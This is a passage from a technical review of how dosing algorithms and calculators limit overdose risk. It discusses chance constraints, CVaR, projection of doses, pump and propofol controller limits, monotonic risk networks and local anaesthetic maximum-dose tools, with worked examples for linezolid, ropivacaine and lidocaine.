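The cap also has a weakness, because it treats 4.9% and 5.1% as completely different. A regimen at 5.1% with excellent attainment is rejected in favor of a mediocre one at 4.9%. Repeating the selection at several tolerated probabilities helps, and traces what Kim and Jang call a safety-utility frontier. In the example, no regimen qualifies below 2%, A is selected from 2%, B from 4.5% and C from 7%. A clinician who had planned to tolerate 4% would learn that tolerating 4.5% raises attainment from 70% to 88%, and might reconsider.

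### Strict priority and thresholds

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study the strictest kind of priority, a lexicographic order, as in alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Their "Safety First" axiom describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. No single score can represent such preferences in general, because with any finite weight λ on risk, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs a small enough difference in risk. For a short, fixed list of regimens, however, a very large λ leads to the same choice as a strict order.

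Always choosing the regimen with the lowest risk of an overdose would be useless for most dosing. Every regimen carries some risk, so the safest choice is always to give no drug. A 5% cap on the risk avoids this because all regimens below the cap count as equally safe and can then be ranked by attainment.

Researchers call this a thresholded lexicographic order, and it is harder to build into a controller that learns by trial and error. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proved that its algorithms converge to the best policy under a strict order. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the few earlier methods for ordered tasks as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most reinforcement learning, does not apply to them.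 Some of those methods failed to reach their goal. A program that chooses from a finite list avoids this difficulty because it simulates every regimen from start to finish.

### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

Optimisation researchers call the 5% cap a chance constraint, a condition that must hold with a stated probability. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, apply one to a simulated oral drug. They look for the smallest dose that satisfies

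P( C_peak ≤ C_ceiling ) ≥ η and E[ AUC ] ≥ AUC_min.

They set η to 0.8, which allows up to a 20% probability that the peak exceeds the ceiling. The exposure condition applies only to the average AUC. If the AUC varies log-normally and its average just meets the minimum, more than half of patients fall below the minimum, so a dosing tool would do better to put a chance constraint on exposure too.

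A chance constraint counts the patients above the ceiling but ignores how far above it they are. Suppose the ceiling is 10 mg/L and two regimens each take 5% of patients over it. If those patients average 11 mg/L under one regimen and 20 mg/L under the other, the constraint treats the two as equally safe. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the difference. At the 95% level, it is the average concentration in the 5% of patients with the highest values. The general formula is

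CVaR_η(C) = min over τ of { τ + E[ max(0, C − τ) ] / (1 − η) },

and the τ that gives the minimum is the concentration that a share η of patients stay below.

Requiring the CVaR to be below the ceiling is stricter than a chance constraint at the same level. If peaks vary log-normally by 30% and the ceiling is 10 mg/L, a 5% chance constraint allows a median peak of 6.1 mg/L, while a limit on the 95% CVaR allows only 5.4 mg/L. The dose is therefore about 12% lower under the CVaR limit, and 1.9% of patients exceed the ceiling instead of 5%.

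The drawback of CVaR is that it depends on the few most extreme patients. With 1,000 virtual patients, the 95% CVaR averages only 50 of them, so a single extreme peak can shift it noticeably. Go and colleagues used 40 samples of the patient's parameters for each simulated measurement and set η to 0.7 for this version, so their average covered only about 12 samples.

Dosing researchers have used related methods for some time. *On Probabilistic Certification of Combined Cancer Therapies Using Strongly Uncertain Models* (2015) designs treatment schedules that shrink a tumour by a set amount with a stated probability, whatever the patient's exact parameters. *Fractional Calculus in Pharmacokinetics* (2019) optimises a schedule for 100 simulated patients and discusses chance constraints and the family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

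### Simulation error near the cap

Regimen B's estimated exceedance probability of 4.5% is only just below the 5% cap. With 1,000 virtual patients, the standard error of this estimate is √(0.045 × 0.955/1,000), or 0.66 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.2% to 5.8% and includes the cap. A cautious developer could require the whole interval to lie below 5%. B would then fail, and the developer would choose A, which has an attainment of only 70%. It is better to simulate more patients, which requires only more computing time. If the estimate is still 4.5% with 10,000 patients, the interval is 4.1% to 4.9%, and B passes.

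The population model behind the virtual patients is uncertain too. Woodward (2026), in *Uncertainty undermines the validity of antimicrobial pharmacodynamics*, argues that attainment figures look more certain than they are because researchers usually publish a single number without the uncertainty in everything used to calculate it. Woodward simulated studies of the antibiotic amikacin with 25 and with 100 subjects. The expected range of exposures in a new patient was similar in both, but the estimate of the 10th percentile of exposure was much less certain with 25 subjects. A developer who sets a ceiling needs the same kind of estimate at the upper end.

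One remedy is to refit the population model to many resampled datasets (the bootstrap) and repeat the simulation with each fit. *Nonstationary Pharmacokinetics of Caspofungin in ICU Patients* reports attainment for an antifungal drug with confidence intervals obtained this way. A developer can compute such an interval for exceedance and require its upper end to stay within the cap.

### Linezolid in critically ill children

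Antibiotic researchers have long selected regimens by target attainment, and commonly accept a regimen if at least 90% of virtual patients reach the target. They define the target relative to the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration that prevents visible bacterial growth in the laboratory.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning combined with population pharmacokinetics*, did this for linezolid, an antibiotic that can lower the platelet count. They fitted a pharmacokinetic model to 213 blood samples from 145 critically ill children and ran 1,000 simulations. The target was a 24-hour AUC of at least 80 times the MIC, and the safety limit was a trough of 7 mg/L. They calculated how many patients exceeded the limit but set no maximum for that share, and weighed it against attainment by judgement. (They also trained a machine-learning model to predict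 concentrations, but they chose the regimens with the pharmacokinetic model.)

The table uses their equations to show what an explicit cap would change for a 20 kg child whose kidneys filter 126 mL/min/1.73 m², the equations' reference values. It uses the study's estimate that clearance varies by 49% and assumes one-hour infusions.

| Regimen | Trough above 7 mg/L | Target attained, MIC 1 mg/L | Target attained, MIC 2 mg/L |
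|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mg/kg every 12 hours | 4% | 77% | 25% |
| 10 mg/kg every 12 hours | 7% | 88% | 41% |
| 8 mg/kg every 8 hours | 18% | 94% | 56% |
| 10 mg/kg every 8 hours | 26% | 98% | 73% |
| 15 mg/kg every 8 hours | 44% | over 99% | 92% |
| 20 mg/kg every 8 hours | 57% | over 99% | 98% |

At an MIC of 1 mg/L, a 5% cap gives 8 mg/kg every 12 hours, which is too little for nearly a quarter of these children. Requiring 90% attainment first and then choosing the lowest exceedance gives 8 mg/kg every 8 hours, which puts 18% over the limit. For this level of kidney function, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend 10 mg/kg every 8 hours at an MIC of 1 mg/L and 20 mg/kg every 8 hours at 2 mg/L. By this calculation, the higher dose puts more than half of such children over the limit. The recommendations cover groups that include children who clear the drug faster, which partly explains the high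 doses for this child. Clinicians may also reasonably put attainment first in a life-threatening infection, because they can monitor platelet counts, but they should know the exceedance probability when they do.

A small change in the limit can change the result. *Therapeutic drug monitoring of linezolid in Chinese premature neonates* uses an upper trough limit of 8 µg/mL instead of 7. With that limit, 10 mg/kg every 12 hours would pass a 5% cap in the example, at 4.8%, and attainment at an MIC of 1 would rise from 77% to 88%.

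The attainment figures are also uncertain because laboratories usually test concentrations that double at each step. As Woodward points out, a reported MIC of 2 mg/L therefore means that the true value lies roughly between 1 and 2. For 8 mg/kg every 8 hours, attainment could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Using the reported value understates attainment and so favours higher doses, which protect against underdosing but put more patients over the ceiling.

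Exposure targets also come from limited data. Woodward simulated 200 patients on vancomycin and looked for the AUC/MIC ratio that best separated successful treatments from failures. The best value was 296, but resampling the same patients often gave values as far apart as 268 and 407. A regimen that reaches 268 in 90% of patients might reach 407 in far fewer.

### Local anaesthetics, propofol and the list of candidates

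The program can only choose from the regimens on its list, so the gaps between them matter. *Comparison of the pharmacokinetic variations of different concentrations of ropivacaine* simulated doses for a 60 kg patient in steps of 0.5 mg/kg. The share of patients above 3.4 µg/mL was 2.2% at 4.5 mg/kg, 5.3% at 5 mg/kg and 11.8% at 5.5 mg/kg. The study recommends at most 300 mg, which is 5 mg/kg for this patient. A 5% cap on the share above 3.4 µg/mL would rule out that dose and leave 4.5 mg/kg, or 270 mg, although a dose between these steps, just below 300 mg, would probably pass too. The simulation did not include pain relief, so the doses cannot be ranked by attainment, and the natural choice is the highest dose that passes.

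Candidate regimens should also stay close to tested doses. Tang and colleagues derived maximum ropivacaine doses of 310 to 335 mg, depending on age, which are about three times what their patients received. They warn against using doses above 300 mg until clinical studies have tested them.

For some drugs, a regimen must be simple to be considered at all. Morse, Hannam and colleagues (2019), in *A manual propofol infusion regimen for neonates and infants*, wanted a schedule that anaesthetists could set by hand. Their simulations predicted that the existing schedules for children under three would produce propofol concentrations of 6–8 µg/mL in the first half hour, so they searched heuristically for rates that would hold 3 µg/mL. Newborns receive 2 mg/kg at the start, then 9 mg/kg an hour, reduced to 7, 6 and 5 mg/kg an hour after 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Children aged one to two need roughly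 one and a half to two times those hourly rates. Aiming for one target concentration lowers exposure overall, but it does not by itself limit how many children exceed the target.

The same kind of rule can determine when to give a dose. Clinicians give dalbavancin, an antibiotic that stays in the body for weeks, as two widely spaced infusions. *Population pharmacokinetics of dalbavancin* describes simulations of 10,000 virtual patients per group, with a third infusion given when attainment fell below 90%.

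### When no regimen qualifies

Sometimes no regimen meets all the criteria. In the linezolid study, only children with severely impaired kidneys reached 90% attainment at an MIC of 4 mg/L. They needed 20 mg/kg every 8 hours, which put 87% of them over the safety limit, and the researchers advised considering a different antibiotic.

A short calculation shows when this has to happen. Suppose the ceiling U and the minimum effective level L apply to the same quantity, which varies log-normally between patients with standard deviation ω on the log scale. One dose can keep at most 5% of patients above U and at least 90% above L only if

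U/L ≥ exp(2.93·ω),

where 2.93 is the sum of the normal quantiles for 95% and 90%, 1.645 and 1.28. The vancomycin range of 400–600 mg·h/L has a ratio of 1.5, so exposure may vary by no more than 14%. With 30% variation, the ceiling would have to be 2.4 times the minimum. If a range is too narrow for the variation between patients, a longer list of doses will not help.

Lidocaine in obese patients seems to be such a case. In *Dosing optimisation of intravenous lidocaine in patients with class 1-3 obesity*, Tognolini, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured concentrations in 30 patients having abdominal surgery, then simulated regimens for a target range of 2.5–5 µg/mL. Current doses had a 0% probability of reaching the range. The best regimen they found was 2 mg/kg of lean body weight over 20 minutes, followed by 3 mg/kg an hour, reduced to 2 mg/kg an hour after 80 minutes. This regimen raised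 the probability to only 18.6%. That figure does not separate patients above the range from those below it, and a developer needs to know how many are above it before allowing a model to recommend a doubled infusion rate.

Developers should decide in advance what the program does when no regimen meets every criterion. It can try further candidates, such as slower infusions or smaller and more frequent doses. It can divide patients into narrower groups, as the linezolid study did by kidney function, so that patients within each group vary less. It can advise another drug, or a cautious first dose followed by a blood test. Clinicians can also relax a criterion, and the program should then display the exceedance probability they are accepting.

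The program should never return the least bad regimen as though it had passed. When no dose satisfied the chance constraint, Go and colleagues used the average cost of the cases that had a solution. This was reasonable for finding a good time to take a blood sample, but in a dosing tool it would hide the patients who have no safe dose.

### Choosing between trained models

The same order works for choosing between trained models. The developer runs each model on the same test patients, discards any model whose doses put too many patients over the ceiling, ranks the rest by attainment, and chooses the simpler model if two are tied. This can select a different model than ranking by average accuracy would. Among the ceftaroline models of Frasca and colleagues, for example, the random forest did better on attainment, although the neural network had the smaller average error.

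In *Optimizing Initial Vancomycin Dosing in Hospitalized Patients Using Machine Learning Approach*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose their model, OPTIVAN, without separating overdoses from underdoses. OPTIVAN uses the planned daily dose and six facts about the patient, including age and kidney function, to predict whether the 24-hour AUC will be between 400 and 600 mg·h/L. Because the prediction is only yes or no, a dose that leads to an AUC of 350 and one that leads to 900 both count as unacceptable, and a developer cannot cap overdoses separately. Choosing a regimen by criteria in order of priority would need a model that predicts both the probability of exceeding 600 and the probability of reaching 400.

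Lee and colleagues chose among four types of model mainly by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case from one class higher than a randomly chosen case from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. OPTIVAN had an AUROC of 0.720 in 268 patients from a second hospital, which the researchers interpret as a correct prediction in 72% of patients. Clinicians' own first doses put only 30% of these patients in range, so the researchers conclude that the tool would more than double that share.

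AUROC does not measure how many patients end up in range. Lee and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.660 and a specificity of 0.688, which imply that OPTIVAN approved 119 of the 268 doses and that 55 of those (46%) were in range. This is a useful improvement on 30%, but more than half of the approved doses were still out of range, and the published figures do not show how many of them were too high.

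### Picking the best of many

Selecting the best of many results overstates a model's performance. Lee and colleagues randomly divided the patients into training and test groups 50 times. OPTIVAN's AUROC was 0.832 in the best run but averaged 0.733 over all 50, close to the 0.720 at the second hospital.

Choosing the best of many simulated regimens has the same effect. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true exceedance probability of 6%, so none should pass a 5% cap. With 1,000 virtual patients, each has about a 10% chance of a simulated exceedance rate of 5% or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is nearly 90%. If all candidates are tested on the same virtual patients, their errors are correlated, so a false pass is less likely, but several unsafe regimens can pass at once. Ranking by target attainment makes this worse, because higher doses tend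 to attain the target more often and to be closer to the cap.

The simplest remedy is to simulate the selected regimen again in new virtual patients and report only the second result. If the regimen fails, the developer should not keep trying new samples until it passes.

Another remedy is a safety margin that allows for the number of candidates. For K candidates and n virtual patients, a standard bound guarantees with probability 1 − δ that no candidate's true exceedance probability is above its simulated one by more than

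√( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

Kim and Jang prove guarantees of this type for their selection rule. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of K, adding candidates widens it only slightly. With 10,000 virtual patients and δ = 5%, it is 1.4 percentage points for three candidates and 2.1 points for 300. The bound is conservative because it makes no assumption about how concentrations vary. For regimen B to pass the 5% cap with this margin, the developer would need about 82,000 virtual patients, which is feasible with an ordinary pharmacokinetic model. Real patients are much scarcer. For a choice among four trained models tested on 268 people, the margin is 9 percentage points, so no model could pass a 5% cap, even with no overdoses in the test.

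## Caps and corrections applied to the recommended dose

Ordered selection works on a list of candidate regimens, but many learned dosing models return a single dose. A developer can limit that dose just before a clinician or a pump gives it. The limit works the same way whatever the model learned, so nobody has to retrain or inspect the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats this step as an ordinary part of a controller's design, since real systems rarely carry out a network's raw output.

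### The cap on one injection

A rapid injection of D mg raises the plasma concentration from c to c + D/V at once. The hard limit for a ceiling L is therefore

D ≤ (L − c)·V.

With L = 5 mg/L, c = 2 mg/L and V = 30 L, the concentration can rise by another 3 mg/L, so the cap is 90 mg. If the model proposes 120 mg, which would raise the concentration to 6 mg/L, the program reduces the dose to 90 mg. It leaves a proposed dose of 60 mg unchanged. If c is already above L, the only permitted dose is zero, and the concentration stays above L until the body has removed enough of the drug.

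A program that recalculates the cap before every dose also deals with accumulation, because c includes whatever remains of earlier doses. This depends on a complete record. If a nurse gave 60 mg after the last blood sample and the program does not include it, the true concentration is close to 4 mg/L, and a "safe" 90 mg takes it to 7. (An error in V has a similar effect.)

The formula limits only the peak concentration. A patient held just under 5 mg/L all day has a 24-hour AUC of almost 120 mg·h/L, which may be too much for a drug whose harm depends on total exposure. Keeping the AUC at or below AUC_max at steady state requires a separate cap of AUC_max·CL on the daily dose.

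### Infusions and delayed effects

For an infusion at a constant rate R lasting T hours, the concentration at the end must not exceed L, which gives

R ≤ CL·(L − c·e^(−kT)) / (1 − e^(−kT)).

If the patient above has a clearance of 3 L/h, then k is 0.1 per hour and the cap for a one-hour infusion is 101 mg. This is slightly more than the 90 mg allowed as an injection, because the body removes some of the drug during the infusion. But if the pump keeps running at 101 mg/h for a second hour, the concentration reaches 7.7 mg/L. The highest rate that is safe indefinitely is CL·L, or only 15 mg/h. A cap on an infusion rate therefore needs a stated duration, or the program has to recalculate it every few minutes.

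Drug concentration at the effect site lags behind concentration in the plasma, so it can keep rising after the pump stops. Suppose the ceiling of 5 mg/L applies to the effect site instead of the plasma. The effect-site concentration is 4.5 mg/L, the plasma concentration is 8 mg/L and halves every 7 minutes, and ke0 is 0.2 per minute. Even if the pump stops at once, the effect-site concentration rises for another 3.6 minutes and peaks at 5.6 mg/L. A program that stops the pump only when the current value reaches the ceiling therefore acts too late. It has to predict the peak that would follow each possible dose and cap the dose on that basis.

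### Clipping and projection

Programmers call the simplest correction clipping:

D_given = min( max(D, 0), D_max ).

The program replaces any recommended dose above the maximum with the maximum, and any negative dose with zero. Yuan and colleagues limited propofol and ketamine doses in burn patients this way. When a controller chooses from a fixed set of doses, the program can instead mask the forbidden ones before the controller chooses. For example, if the options are 0, 50, 100 and 150 mg and the cap is 90 mg, only 0 and 50 mg remain.

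Clipping each dose separately fails when a limit applies to several drugs together. Suppose the maximum is 300 mg for lidocaine alone and 225 mg for ropivacaine alone, and the two doses, as percentages of their maximums, must not total more than 100%. If a model recommends 240 mg of lidocaine and 135 mg of ropivacaine, clipping changes neither dose because each is below its own maximum, but the percentages are 80% and 60%, which total 140%.

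Projection replaces the proposal a with the nearest permitted combination:

a_given = the a′ in K that minimises ‖a′ − a‖²,

where K is the set of permitted combinations. For a single dose with a maximum, this is the same as clipping. For two drugs, the answer depends on how the developer measures distance.

| Correction | Lidocaine | Ropivacaine |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed doses | 240 mg | 135 mg |
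| Nearest permitted pair, measured in mg | 197 mg | 77 mg |
| Nearest permitted pair, measured in fractions of each maximum | 180 mg | 90 mg |
| Both doses reduced by the same percentage | 171 mg | 96 mg |

All three corrections bring the combined dose exactly to the limit, but they leave different ropivacaine doses, from 77 to 96 mg. Measuring distance in milligrams reduces the ropivacaine dose more because each milligram of ropivacaine uses up more of the combined limit. The nearest pair of doses is not necessarily the best for the patient, and a developer who wants to preserve more of the longer-acting drug has to weight the distance measure to do so.

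If a single dose of an antibiotic must be 110 mg to work and the cap is 90 mg, the nearest permitted dose exposes the patient to the drug with little prospect of benefit. A program that lowers the dose to the cap without reporting the change would hide this problem. The program should display both the proposed dose and the permitted one, so that a clinician can consider a slower infusion or a different drug.

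Clipping can also interfere with training. If a network learns with a 90 mg cap in place, proposals of 120 mg and 500 mg both become 90 mg and receive the same reward. The gradient is then zero, so training does not correct the excessive proposals. This does no harm while the cap works, but a faulty cap would let an excessive dose through. A small penalty on the gap between the proposed and permitted doses restores the gradient.

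*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes projection the network's last layer and lets gradients pass through it, so the network trains on the doses it will actually give. The permitted set can change with the patient's state, but it must be convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted combinations is also permitted. A rule such as "either drug, but never both" breaks this condition. Developers can instead leave the controller unchanged and treat the correction as part of its environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) examines the choice between these two arrangements. For a given proposal, the patient receives the same corrected dose under either arrangement, but the controllers may learn to propose different doses.

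### Limits inside the infusion pump

Hospitals already use pumps with drug databases and dose limits that cap what a person types in. Chandran Suja, Detry and colleagues (2025), in *Transport physics‐informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps*, built limits into a learned controller that manages several pumps at once. The controller addresses a delay before the drug enters the body. Drugs from several pumps mix in a shared line, and the fluid between a pump and the catheter tip can be up to ten times the volume of drug infused in an hour. In children, the delivery rate can take more than 30 minutes to reach the rate the clinician set.

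The controller shortens this delay by running the pumps faster at first, which creates a risk of delivering too much. Its planning algorithm therefore works under three kinds of limit. Each pump's flow must stay between zero and a maximum. The drug concentration entering the line may vary only by a set fraction from its intended value. And the drug leaving the catheter must satisfy

delivery rate at the tip ≤ β × intended delivery rate,

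so that β = 1.1, for example, would allow a 10% overshoot. A limit on each pump alone would not be enough, because speeding up one pump also pushes along the other drugs already in the line.

Chandran Suja and colleagues also scale the controller's output so that it cannot correspond to a flow outside the allowed range. The output is a number from −1 to 1, where 0 stands for the rate the clinician set and 1 for the maximum. If the set rate is 1 mL/h and the maximum is 3 mL/h, an output of 0.5 means 2 mL/h. Their laboratory tests used food dyes in place of drugs. The limits constrain how far delivery departs from the clinician's setting, so if that setting is too high for the patient, the controller will still deliver too much.

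### Safety systems around a propofol controller

A pump's maximum is usually far too high to serve as a safety ceiling. *Constrained Control of Depth of Hypnosis During Induction Phase* (2018) limits propofol flow to between 0 and 600 mL/h. At the usual strength of 10 mg/mL, the upper limit is 100 mg a minute, about 14 times the cap that Yuan and colleagues set for a 70 kg patient.

The study's main protection changes the target instead of the dose. A program called a reference governor sits between the clinician's target and the controller. It predicts how the patient would respond if the controller's current target stayed fixed, and moves that target towards the clinician's only as fast as the predicted safety margin allows. The controller overdosed all 44 virtual patients when it received the clinician's target directly. A simple filter that smoothed the change in target reduced the number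 to 5, and the governor reduced it to 0, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6%. Each prediction took about 5 milliseconds, which is negligible for a drug that acts over minutes. The controller regulated the depth of anaesthesia, not the plasma concentration.

van Heusden, West and colleagues, in *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, proposed limits based on propofol's therapeutic range. Their title also names a fault that any cap can cause in a feedback controller. Many controllers increase the dose for as long as the patient is too lightly anaesthetised. Suppose the demanded rate rises by 1 mg/min every minute, the cap is 10 mg/min, and the patient remains too light for ten minutes after the demand reaches the cap. By then the demand is 20 mg/min. When the patient finally passes the target and the demand starts to fall at the same pace, the pump keeps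 running at the maximum for another ten minutes. Engineers call this windup. The usual remedy is to stop the demand from growing while the cap is active.

According to *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018), a well-designed controller should reach the limits only in patients who respond very unusually. When that happens, the cap keeps the dose within the therapeutic range and alerts the clinician, who decides whether the patient needs more. A cap that is active in every third patient would indicate a poor controller or a badly chosen limit.

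The same work discusses a further limit to protect blood pressure. Propofol lowers blood pressure at different concentrations from those at which it deepens anaesthesia, and with a different delay. A system can therefore track a separate effect site for blood pressure and cap the concentration there. As in target-controlled infusion, these systems use predicted concentrations, in this case for an average patient.

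### Correcting the forecast while the dose stays the same

A program can apply a correction to the wrong quantity. *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (Han, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIT, a diffusion model that generates possible futures for a patient under a given treatment plan. The model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a plausible patient state remains. It then adds that state to the history and uses the updated history to generate the next state.

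In one experiment the researchers set an exposure limit of 3 (in the simulator's units) and corrected every generated state that exceeded it. If z is the model's internal description of the patient and Ĉ(z) the exposure it implies, the correction is

z ← z − [ max(0, Ĉ(z) − 3) / (‖∇Ĉ(z)‖² + ε) ]·∇Ĉ(z),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gradient ∇Ĉ is the direction in which exposure rises fastest, and the formula moves z the opposite way, just far enough to remove the excess if exposure changes in a straight line. Since it does not, the researchers repeated the step three times.

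The correction was tested on 512 simulated patients who received treatment at every step. In one simulator setting, where the treatment was highly persistent, it cut violations from 89.6% to 1.0% of the generated states. With persistence set to zero, it cut them only from 92.8% to 27.7%. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment does not establish why they differ so much.

A made-up example shows one way violations can remain after correction. Suppose the exposure limit is 3 and Ĉ(z) = z². If z starts at 3, the exposure is 9, and three corrections bring it to 4, then 3.06, then 3.0003. The last value is harmless but still counts as a violation, and more steps would bring it closer to 3 but never below. Aiming for 2.95 instead of 3 would solve this. The published percentages do not separate tiny excesses from large ones, so it is unclear how serious the remaining 27.7% were.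 Any program that corrects in a fixed number of steps needs a final check and a rule for handling results that still fail.

The more important problem is that the dosing plan never changed. In ADMIT's equations for drug exposure, each step keeps a fraction λ of the previous exposure and adds the new dose:

exposure next = λ·(exposure now) + dose.

With λ = 0.78, the value in the researchers' tumour simulator, and a dose of 1 at every step, exposure passes 3 at the fifth dose and eventually reaches about 4.5. Correcting the forecast makes the simulated patient's exposure appear to stay at 3, although the planned doses would still raise it to about 4.5. A clinician who compared treatment plans using such forecasts could choose an overdose because the correction hid it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the unchanged plan may imply exposure above the limit and that fewer violations do not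 establish clinical safety.

They also describe an alternative, an action gate, which withholds any dose that would take exposure over the limit. In this example, the gate would withhold the fifth dose and then about every second one. A developer could also reduce the doses instead of skipping them. A dose of 0.66 per step would keep exposure below 3 indefinitely. Both methods cap the dose, so the forecast describes the treatment the patient would actually receive. The percentages above apply only to the correction of states.

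### Networks in which risk can only rise with dose

To cap a dose by its predicted risk, a program has to find the highest dose whose predicted risk is acceptable. An unconstrained network can make this search unreliable because its predicted risk may fall as the dose rises. Suppose it predicts a 12% risk of harm at 150 mg, 9% at 200 mg and 14% at 250 mg. With a 10% limit, the program would reject 150 mg and accept 200 mg, which is wrong if the harm becomes more likely at higher doses. Such dips can come from noise, or from hospital records in which the frailest patients received the lowest doses.

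A monotonic network rules the dips out by its construction. One simple design is

risk = S( b(x) + Σ vⱼ·S( wⱼ·D + uⱼ(x) ) ), with every vⱼ ≥ 0 and wⱼ ≥ 0,

where D is the dose, x the patient's other characteristics and S a function that only rises. Increasing D can then never lower any term, so the predicted risk can never fall. The functions b and uⱼ are unrestricted, and age or blood pressure can affect the prediction in any direction.

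Sarullo, Samad and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Knowledge Inclusive Monotonic Neural Network Guides Patient-Specific Induction of General Anesthesia*, trained a monotonic network on 201,000 patient records. It predicts whether mean arterial pressure will fall below 65 mmHg in the first ten minutes after induction, given the doses of propofol and fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. Among the standard methods, ordinary neural networks and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, predicted best, but their predictions broke the rule that more drug means more risk. The monotonic network, which is restricted to follow that rule, performed comparably and gave smoother, more plausible maps of risk across the two doses.

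The doses permitted under a cap have no gaps. If 200 mg is acceptable for a given patient, so is every lower dose, so a program can find the highest acceptable dose by repeatedly halving the range. For a range of 0 to 300 mg, nine predictions are enough to locate it to within 1 mg. With two drugs, lowering either dose never makes an acceptable combination unacceptable.

But a monotonic network can still be unsafe, because monotonicity constrains only the direction of the effect, not its size. If the true risks at three increasing doses are 10%, 20% and 40%, a network that predicts 10%, 11% and 12% is monotonic, yet a 15% limit would permit the highest dose. A flat prediction is also monotonic, because it never falls. Biased records could well produce one, since where risk appears to fall as the dose rises, the closest curve the network can fit is flat.

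In the ADMIT experiments, every version of the model correctly predicted that a higher sustained dose would shrink the simulated tumour more. Without drug exposure as an input, the model slightly underestimated the difference in effect between two doses, predicting 96% of the true value. With exposure included, it predicted only 84%, although its forecasts of tumour volume became more accurate.

Monotonicity does not limit the dose either, so the developer still has to choose the acceptable risk and apply a cap. The study by Sarullo and colleagues also concerns blood pressure, not plasma concentration. Monotonicity suits only quantities that rise with dose. The probability that a patient's vancomycin exposure is between 400 and 600 mg·h/L rises and then falls as the dose increases, so a monotonic network would be wrong for it, though it would suit the separate probabilities of exceeding 400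 and of exceeding 600.

### Maximum-dose calculators for local anaesthetics

Anaesthetists already know caps as maximum doses. LoAD Calc, a phone app from the Geneva University Hospitals, calculates the largest safe single dose of three local anaesthetics (lidocaine, ropivacaine and levobupivacaine). In *Development and Preliminary Validation of LoAD Calc*, Suppan, Beckmann and colleagues (2021) collected the app's rules from the literature and chose the lowest value whenever sources disagreed. They acknowledge that some rules rest on expert opinion rather than strong evidence.

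The calculation starts from a limit per kilogram and an absolute maximum. For lidocaine and levobupivacaine, the limit rises if the solution contains epinephrine (adrenaline), which narrows blood vessels and slows absorption.

| Drug | Without epinephrine | With epinephrine |
|---|---|---|
| Lidocaine | 3 mg/kg, at most 300 mg | 7 mg/kg, at most 400 mg |
| Levobupivacaine | 2 mg/kg, at most 150 mg | 3 mg/kg, at most 150 mg |
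| Ropivacaine | 3 mg/kg, at most 225 mg | 3 mg/kg, at most 225 mg |

In effect, the app calculates the dose from the lowest of three weights: the patient's actual weight, the ideal weight for their height and sex, and 70 kg. This makes some of the absolute maximum doses redundant. For example, the weight-based dose of ropivacaine can't exceed 3 mg/kg × 70 kg = 210 mg, so the 225 mg maximum never applies.

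The app then reduces the dose by 20% if one risk factor is present and by 30% if there are two or more. The factors are age over 70, kidney, liver or heart failure beyond set thresholds, pregnancy, and drugs that slow the breakdown of local anaesthetics. For a mixture, the app calculates the first drug's dose as a percentage of its maximum and limits the second drug to the remaining percentage of its own maximum. Finally, the app converts the result to millilitres and rounds down.

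For a 75-year-old woman who weighs 90 kg and is 160 cm tall, the app bases the ropivacaine dose on her ideal weight of about 52 kg. This gives 157 mg, which the 20% reduction for age lowers to 126 mg. In a 3.75 mg/mL solution that is 33.5 mL, which the app rounds down to 33 mL, or 124 mg. A calculation from her actual weight would allow 270 mg.

These rules limit the dose in milligrams, which is only loosely related to the drug's concentration in the blood. The app does not adjust for the injection site, although the drug enters the blood faster from tissue with a rich blood supply. It also covers only single doses. Its limits are still in a reasonable range, judging by the evidence on concentration. The 210 mg maximum for ropivacaine is close to the 217 mg that simulations by Tang and colleagues imply for a ceiling of 2.2 µg/mL in younger adults. However, three of the ten liver surgery patients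 studied by Zhang and colleagues exceeded 2.2 µg/mL after 3 mg/kg, the app's starting limit.

Other calculators use different numbers. MDCalc's *Local Anesthetic Dosing Calculator* no longer allows a higher dose when the solution contains epinephrine, because the toxicology textbook it follows dropped that adjustment. Johns Hopkins' *SafeLocal* tracks how much of the maximum a patient has already received and how much remains, which helps when a surgeon injects in stages. Official limits also differ. The review *Local Anaesthetic Systemic Toxicity in Dental and Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery* lists two British limits for the same lidocaine solution with epinephrine, 4.4 mg/kg up to 300 mg and 7 mg/kg up to 500 mg. A healthy 70 kg adult could receive 300 mg under the first and 490 mg under the second, about 1.6 times as much, while LoAD Calc would allow 400 mg.

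When several limits apply, the lowest one determines the dose allowed. The Canadian Dental Association (2026) gives dentists this rule for lidocaine, which has a maximum of about 500 mg per appointment regardless of the patient's weight. The review in dentistry also applies it to epinephrine, with a limit of 200 µg in healthy adults and 40 µg in people with heart disease. At 12.5 µg/mL, a patient with heart disease reaches the epinephrine limit at 3.2 mL of solution, which contains only 64 mg of lidocaine. A program that checked only lidocaine would permit several times too much solution for this patient. The review also stresses that clinicians should give the lowest dose that works rather than aim for the maximum.

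### The randomised trial of LoAD Calc

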